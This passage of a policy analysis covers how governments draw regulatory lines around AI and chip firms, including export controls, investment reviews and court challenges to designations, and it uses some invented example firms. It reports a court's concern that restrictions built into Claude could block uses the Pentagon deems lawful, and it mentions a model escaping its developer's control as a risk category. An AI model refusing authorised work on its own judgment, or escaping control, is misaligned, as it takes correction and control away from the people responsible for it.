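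China paused the October controls the following month and has extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The American suspension ends on the same day, so both ownership tests could return together. China has also suspended, until 27 January, separate restrictions on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China still requires licences for these minerals and forbids exports to the American military.

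### Manus and the company that moved

Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December. On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)).

The order relied on China's 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investment. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls it probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under those rules. The commission gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer the test from the order's wording. O'Melveny, another law firm, notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any legal entity. The firm concludes that moving abroad doesn't protect a company whose founders, core technology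 or research facilities come from China or keep ties there.

This origin test is broader than the American headquarters test because it depends on where a company began, which doesn't change if the company moves its managers, and perhaps even its engineers. The test is also very hard to plan around, because nobody has said how long a company's connection to China lasts or how much of the technology must be Chinese. Officials gave clearer instructions to Moonshot AI and StepFun, two Chinese developers, telling them to turn down American investment unless they had clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026).

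Undoing the deal was awkward because Meta had already paid and taken on Manus's staff. By June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). In October, The Information reported that Manus had raised more than $500 million after the deal was undone.

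### The Dutch order against one firm

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. They would fall far below any American performance threshold, but carmakers need them in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential goods in emergencies, to take the power to block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" that could cost Europe important technology.

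The Netherlands has an ordinary law for screening takeovers of sensitive firms, but it reaches back only to September 2020, and Wingtech had bought Nexperia before then. A rule that examines ownership only when it changes will miss a danger that appears years after the sale. The emergency law filled that gap but was less predictable, because no legal definition would have allowed Nexperia to foresee the order.

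China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short. The minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, after talks with Beijing. But Wingtech didn't regain control of Nexperia, because an Amsterdam court had separately taken that control away, and the court's measures remain in place.

### Under two systems at once

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

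| Rule | Firms it reaches | How it draws the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Number, which officials can override | In force |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers and data centre owners | Sector and company size | In force through national laws |
| UK investment rules | Buyers of AI, chip and data infrastructure firms | Sector and size of stake | In force; revision announced |
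| UK cyber bill | Data centre operators | Number (megawatts) | Duties not yet in force |
| China's infrastructure rules | Operators in key sectors, and indirectly their suppliers | Sector, then designation by name | In force |
| China's October 2025 export controls | Foreign buyers, including chip makers | Name and 50 percent ownership | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's investment review | Foreign buyers of sensitive firms, including some that have left China | Official discretion | In force |
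| Dutch emergency order | Nexperia | Name | Suspended; court measures continue |

For a developer, two sets of rules mostly mean more work. Corvane, the invented leading laboratory, is over both the European and the Californian thresholds. It could reuse much of its testing and security work, but would face separate deadlines and regulators. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026), a security consultant's opinion piece, advises companies facing British and European cyber rules to handle them as a single matter for the board, which is sensible as long as a company can obey both.

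A takeover is different because one government's refusal is enough to stop it. Wenmo, the imaginary Shenzhen start-up with a Singaporean holding company, might persuade BIS that it is now run from Singapore, which would let it buy American chips there. Beijing could still treat it as Chinese and forbid its sale to an American company. Moving abroad might therefore get the company its chips without helping the investors who hoped to sell their shares.

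Nexperia's case is the worst of these because Dutch and Chinese courts are acting against opposite sides of the same dispute. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia and to drop certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no force in China (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, 2026). A Chinese court had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker (*Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, China Daily, 2026).

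The officials whom the Amsterdam court appointed to run Nexperia are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). BIS put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia until the rule was suspended and would cover it again in January. If outsiders bought more than half of Nexperia, it would no longer meet the rule's 50 percent test, unless the buyers included other firms on the list. But Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that a court in Dongguan has barred six parties to a related lawsuit from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries. Selling a majority stake could therefore put those parties in breach of the Chinese order, and the new owners might never gain control of the factory in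 Dongguan.

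## When is a boundary arbitrary, and what can a firm do about it?

A boundary is arbitrary if officials treat similar firms differently without a reason, if it has nothing to do with the risk, or if officials move it for an unrelated purpose. American courts have rejected several designations for faults like these, though a firm that wins in court may stay on the list. Export controls are much harder to challenge, because Congress exempted them from the usual court review.

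### Three kinds of arbitrariness

- **Unequal treatment.** Officials restrict one firm but not another that is the same in every way that matters. Suppose they make Corvane delay a model because it can break into networks, while a rival sells one that does so equally well.
- **An irrelevant line.** The test doesn't track the danger. A rule against theft of model weights that covered only developers with more than 500 employees would leave out a laboratory of 80 people with one of the world's best models.
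- **An ulterior purpose.** Officials move the line for a reason unconnected to the risk, such as another government's promise to buy more soybeans.

A threshold isn't arbitrary just because it looks unfair to the firms closest to it. A developer that uses 1.01 × 10^26 operations has to report and one that uses 0.99 × 10^26 doesn't, though nobody could say which model was more dangerous. But any other number would separate another pair of similar developers, and judging every model individually would cost more and produce its own mistakes. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in a 1928 dissent that when a line is needed but there is no exact way to place it, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

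A legislature therefore needs a reason for what it measures and for roughly where it sets the threshold, but not for the exact number. The 10^26 threshold meets this standard, because compute is a fair guide to capability and a threshold in that region covers the leading laboratories and few others. California's revenue test does worse, because it exempts Larkspur, the well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

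### What an American court will review

Courts review most federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", goes beyond the agency's legal powers, or skips a required procedure. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said an agency must examine the relevant facts and explain how they led to its decision. A decision is arbitrary if the agency ignores an important part of the problem, relies on something Congress didn't want it to consider, or gives a reason that the evidence contradicts.

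The judge can uphold the agency's decision without asking whether it was the best one. On questions of fact, the agency needs only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept, and courts are especially reluctant to overrule predictions about national security. But the judge considers only the reasons the agency gave for its decision, so government lawyers can't defend it later with new ones.

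The act applies to agencies, not legislatures. A developer challenging the thresholds in California's SB 53 would have to argue that they are unconstitutional, and courts uphold an ordinary economic rule if they can find any rational basis for it.

Export controls are mostly exempt from the act too. Kelley Drye points out that under section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, BIS doesn't have to give notice of a rule, take comments or delay its start. The same section removes BIS's decisions from the ordinary standard of court review. A company on the Entity List can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but either is hard to prove, and a foreign company with no presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, argued that the law didn't let BIS list companies over forced labour. In 2022 the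 federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the listing, because such a claim succeeds only if the agency made an extreme error.

Alibaba's prospects therefore depend on which list it is challenging. It sued in June 2026 to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. The ordinary standard applies to that suit, but not to Alibaba's planned challenge to the Entity List entry for its Singaporean subsidiary Apex.

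### MetLife, Xiaomi and Luokung

The best-known failed designation comes from financial regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can designate a company outside banking if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises that company. The council designated MetLife, an insurer, in December 2014, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the decision in March 2016.

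Collyer found that the council had broken its own published guidance, in which it had promised to consider how likely a company was to get into trouble (*p* in the earlier formula for deciding whether to cover a firm). The council had considered only the harm if MetLife did (*H*), and it had refused to weigh what designation would cost the company (*B*). The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

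The ruling lets firms hold an agency to the criteria it publishes. This helps firms, but it also gives officials a reason to keep their criteria secret, as with the cyber benchmark for frontier models, to avoid this kind of challenge.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, won in court because the Pentagon's evidence against it was weak. In January 2021 the Pentagon put it on an earlier version of its list of Chinese military companies, which would have forced American investors to sell their shares in it. The Pentagon cited Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder for helping to build socialism. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing. He noted that some 500 entrepreneurs had received the award and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He also ruled that a company was "affiliated" with the Chinese military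 only through common ownership or effective control.

That May, Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, for much the same reasons. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi the same month, and neither company was on the new investment blacklist that President Biden introduced in June.

### Hesai and DJI

Congress had by then written a broader definition for a new Pentagon list, under section 1260H of the defence act for 2021. A company can qualify if it contributes to China's defence industry and knowingly receives help from the Chinese government through science and technology programmes tied to military planning. Companies on the list can't contract with the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security or receive certain support from the Department of Energy. From 2027 the Pentagon also can't buy their products through third parties. The list grew to 188 companies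 in June 2026, according to CNA.

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, lost most of its challenge under this definition in the federal appeals court in Washington on 14 August (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). The Pentagon had shown that a Chinese planning agency recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". This status was even more common than the award to Xiaomi's founder, but it came with tax breaks and cash subsidies. The court accepted a news article describing these benefits as enough evidence that DJI received them, and gave no weight to the unsupported claim by DJI's lawyers that it never had.

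DJI also complained of unequal treatment because the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same status and made products with military uses. The court replied that an agency must explain why it departs from an earlier decision on a similar case, but there was no sign that the Pentagon had ever considered those three companies. Officials can therefore list one firm without ever considering its competitors. An agency with limited staff cannot review every firm at once, but this makes unequal treatment very hard to prove when the list is far from complete.

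DJI won on one point. The Pentagon also had to show that the company contributes to China's defence industry, but it blacked out its entire explanation. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* explains that the lower court had upheld the Pentagon's finding without reading the classified version, relying on the government's court filings and other parts of the report. The lower court may now read the classified evidence, and DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

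The Pentagon listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, as a Chinese military company in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. Government lawyers concluded they couldn't win, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October the Pentagon removed Hesai and immediately listed it again on new evidence. A judge upheld the new listing in 2025, partly because of an article suggesting a link with a state company that supplies electronics to the Chinese military (Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025)).

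The appeals court reversed that decision on 18 August 2026 without deciding whether the evidence was good enough. According to Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, the Constitution required the Pentagon to tell Hesai it intended to list the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The government argued that these steps wouldn't have changed the result. The court answered that nobody could know, because Hesai never had the chance to respond.

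DJI had made a similar complaint and lost four days earlier, mainly because its lawyers chose a different argument. A company isn't entitled to a hearing just because its reputation was harmed. Hesai pointed out that listing also automatically shuts it out of government contracts, and that additional harm is enough. DJI argued on appeal only that the stigma had largely kept it from doing business, which was hard to believe because it had about 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market.

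Clough (2026) reports in *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* that Hesai remains listed despite its victory. In June, while both appeals were pending, the Pentagon had published a new list and given new reasons for including DJI. A company can therefore spend two years defeating one designation and still be subject to another.

Companies can still successfully challenge a listing under the broader definition. In early August a judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from listing WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, because the government lacked evidence. *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) compares the listing to a scarlet letter warning everyone to keep away.

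### Anthropic's two cases

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic started as a contract dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's current name. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for some time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025 it began to insist that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

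On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivery, but the government later accepted that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining ground was that it did not trust Anthropic,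 largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin found that the law is aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant treating the company as essential. After the announcement, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic. Neither the threat nor the negotiations fit a real fear of sabotage. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which less drastic measures it considered and why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed none. MeriTalk reports that Lin blocked the designation permanently but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

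In **the Washington case**, however, the appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work that the Pentagon considers authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because Anthropic's motives didn't matter under this law.

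The majority's reading would cover a great many suppliers. A company whose drone software blocks flights near airports also builds in a restriction that a general might want to override. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not this kind of risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority worried that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every supplier's models are unpredictable, so this concern can't explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic.

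The Pentagon has a better answer to the charge of unequal treatment. Hegseth said its other suppliers had never raised such concerns, which is a real difference between them and Anthropic. That difference easily justifies buying from someone else, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude anywhere in their Pentagon work, as the designation does.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The majority had called the Pentagon's procedural failures harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed the decision. Five weeks earlier, another panel of the same court had refused to make that assumption in Hesai's case. The government opposed Anthropic's request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026,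 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What made designations fail or stand

| Firm | Designation | Main reason for the ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
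|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | Systemic importance, 2014 | Council ignored likelihood and cost | Free of it; appeal dropped |
| Xiaomi | Pentagon's earlier list, 2021 | Weak evidence; no military control | Off the list |
| Luokung | Pentagon's earlier list, 2021 | Much the same as Xiaomi | Off the list |
| WuXi AppTec | Section 1260H list, 2026 | Lack of evidence | Won a temporary block in August |
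| Hesai | Section 1260H list, 2024 | No notice or chance to reply | Still listed |
| DJI | Section 1260H list, 2025 | No public evidence for one finding | Still listed; case back in lower court |
| Anthropic | Supply chain risk, section 3252 | Retaliation; no sign of sabotage; skipped steps | Won a permanent block |
| Anthropic | Supply chain risk, section 4713 | Reasonable fear of built-in restrictions | Designation stands; rehearing request pending |

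The wording of the law seems to have mattered more than how dangerous the firm was. Anthropic behaved the same way in both of its cases, but was protected only where the law said "adversary" rather than "any person". Xiaomi benefited from a narrow reading of "affiliated", but the current definition expressly includes companies only indirectly affiliated with certain Chinese bodies. Congress can therefore make designations nearly immune to challenge by defining the target loosely, which also makes it easier for officials to designate firms that pose little risk.

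Courts were fairly good at identifying boundaries based on irrelevant criteria when officials had to put their evidence on record. For example, an award for building socialism is plainly weak evidence of military ties. Courts did less about unequal treatment, and they dealt with an ulterior purpose mainly when it also violated a constitutional right, as Lin found that it did for Anthropic.

### Trading coverage away

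The Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule, and this boundary seems to have moved for a reason unrelated to the rule's aim. Nothing suggests that listed firms had stopped buying through new companies by then, and the White House described the suspension as part of a trade deal in which China paused its new controls on rare earths.

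The government can fairly say that its purpose was partly national security, since American chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need rare earths. A president may reasonably accept more smuggling through subsidiaries in return for a supply of magnets. But BIS has not published a comparison of the two risks. Beijing also learns from the arrangement that threatening to cut supplies can change which Chinese companies the United States restricts. Meanwhile, exporters can't tell whether to spend money on tracing their customers' owners for a rule that may not return.

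Officials gave a different explanation for letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When President Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he said sales would protect national security and support American jobs, and that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. His advisers argued that selling China good chips, but not the best ones, would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei.

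This explains why the government allows sales, but not why it approved particular buyers. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation that found about two dozen approved buyers and server assemblers, some of them tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Commerce doesn't normally publish its reasons for individual licences, and the law keeps applications confidential. When Commerce approved chips for Tencent, the company had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba only in June 2026, after the approvals on record.

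The two departments' decisions don't strictly conflict, because the Pentagon's list limits what the government buys and the licence covers what Nvidia sells. But if Tencent helps China's military, selling it AI chips carries the risk that the chip controls are meant to prevent. Commerce may have decided that inspections and limits on remote use were enough. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell a careful exception from unequal treatment, and the government's share of the proceeds makes them suspect an ulterior motive. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, so any harm is mostly hypothetical.

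### Do large developers write their own thresholds?

Firms can also influence a boundary before anyone applies it. After the bargaining over California's revenue threshold, the lobbying moved to Washington in 2026. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, cites reports in the Washington Examiner that OpenAI's lobbyists backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for the rules.

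The usual worry is that large developers want rules that small rivals can't afford. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $5 billion a year, but half for a firm that earns $10 million. Chris Lehane of OpenAI answered that a federal law should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and reduce the concentration of power.

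High thresholds support his answer. The FRONTIER Act would not require an audit of the small firm in the example unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. A large developer that wanted to burden its rivals would lobby for a low threshold. The firms just below a high threshold gain the most from it, and they have the strongest reason to lobby for raising it a little further.

The danger is greater in the duties that the thresholds trigger. If only three organisations can assess a very large developer and each has a nine-month queue, a growing laboratory may have to wait while established ones keep an assessor on retainer. Rules modelled on one company's methods could also make other safe methods look like violations. *Amuse on X* proposes that the law make assessors publish their waiting times and let developers take valid results from one assessor to another. These proposals would help,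 but developers might then shop around for a lenient assessor, so the government would also need to check the assessors' work.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays an October Politico report on the contents of a bill Anthropic has drafted. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

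That last part would suit Anthropic very well after its models went offline in June 2026. That doesn't make it a bad idea, because every other developer would also get a hearing before a judge. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

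### Discretion and its safeguards

Officials have good reasons to want some discretion. Their evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and publishing it could expose the source. They may also need to act within days, before a buyer takes delivery of a shipment. And firms that know in advance where the line is can stay just outside it, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip.

In April 2026, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military can't base its plans on a crucial supplier that reserves control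 over lawful uses. This is a strong case for letting the Pentagon choose its suppliers, but a much weaker one for letting it designate them without an explanation.

**Written reasons** are the easiest safeguard to provide. A 2024 amendment requires the Pentagon to publish its justification for each company on the unclassified part of its list. It also lets a judge read classified evidence in private, so the government can defend its decision without exposing a source. BIS could publish a short reason for approving a sensitive export licence, leaving out prices and technical details.

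A right to reply before being listed would often improve the decision. If the Pentagon had shown DJI the article about subsidies before listing it in January 2025, the company could have sent its accounts, and both sides might have avoided years of litigation. In Hesai's case, the government objected that a warned company could hide its ownership or move assets into new firms. The court accepted that a specific danger could justify acting without warning, citing an earlier case about a yacht that its owner could have sailed away. But Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was watching it.

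A chip buyer that expects to be put on the Entity List can stockpile chips first. To limit this, the Bureau of Industry and Security could list the company provisionally at once, send it the unclassified evidence, then read its reply and make a final decision within 90 days. A company listed by mistake would lose some business, but it wouldn't have to wait years for an answer.

The Pentagon's list is already subject to **periodic review**. The Pentagon must publish and update it at least once a year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). As DJI found, annual updates can also help the government by letting it replace a weak justification while a court is still considering it. A court could reduce this problem by reviewing the new reasons in the same case.

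**An expiry date** requires officials to renew a designation to keep it in force, instead of requiring the firm to seek its removal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire, but Entity List entries don't. Suppose BIS had 3,000 entries, renewed each every three years and spent ten hours on each renewal. That would take 10,000 hours a year, or about five full-time staff, which is affordable. BIS might miss a deadline and accidentally lift the restrictions on a dangerous company, so an entry could stay in force for a short grace period while Congress was told of the delay.

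A route off the list works only if the firm knows what to change. DJI petitioned the Pentagon after its first listing in 2022, and the Pentagon refused. The June 2026 entry at least includes a government award and a link to a military-civil fusion zone, and a company could give up an award or leave a zone. The Entity List's unanimity rule lets a single department keep a company listed indefinitely. A majority vote, with written reasons for a refusal, would give a harmless company a realistic chance of leaving.
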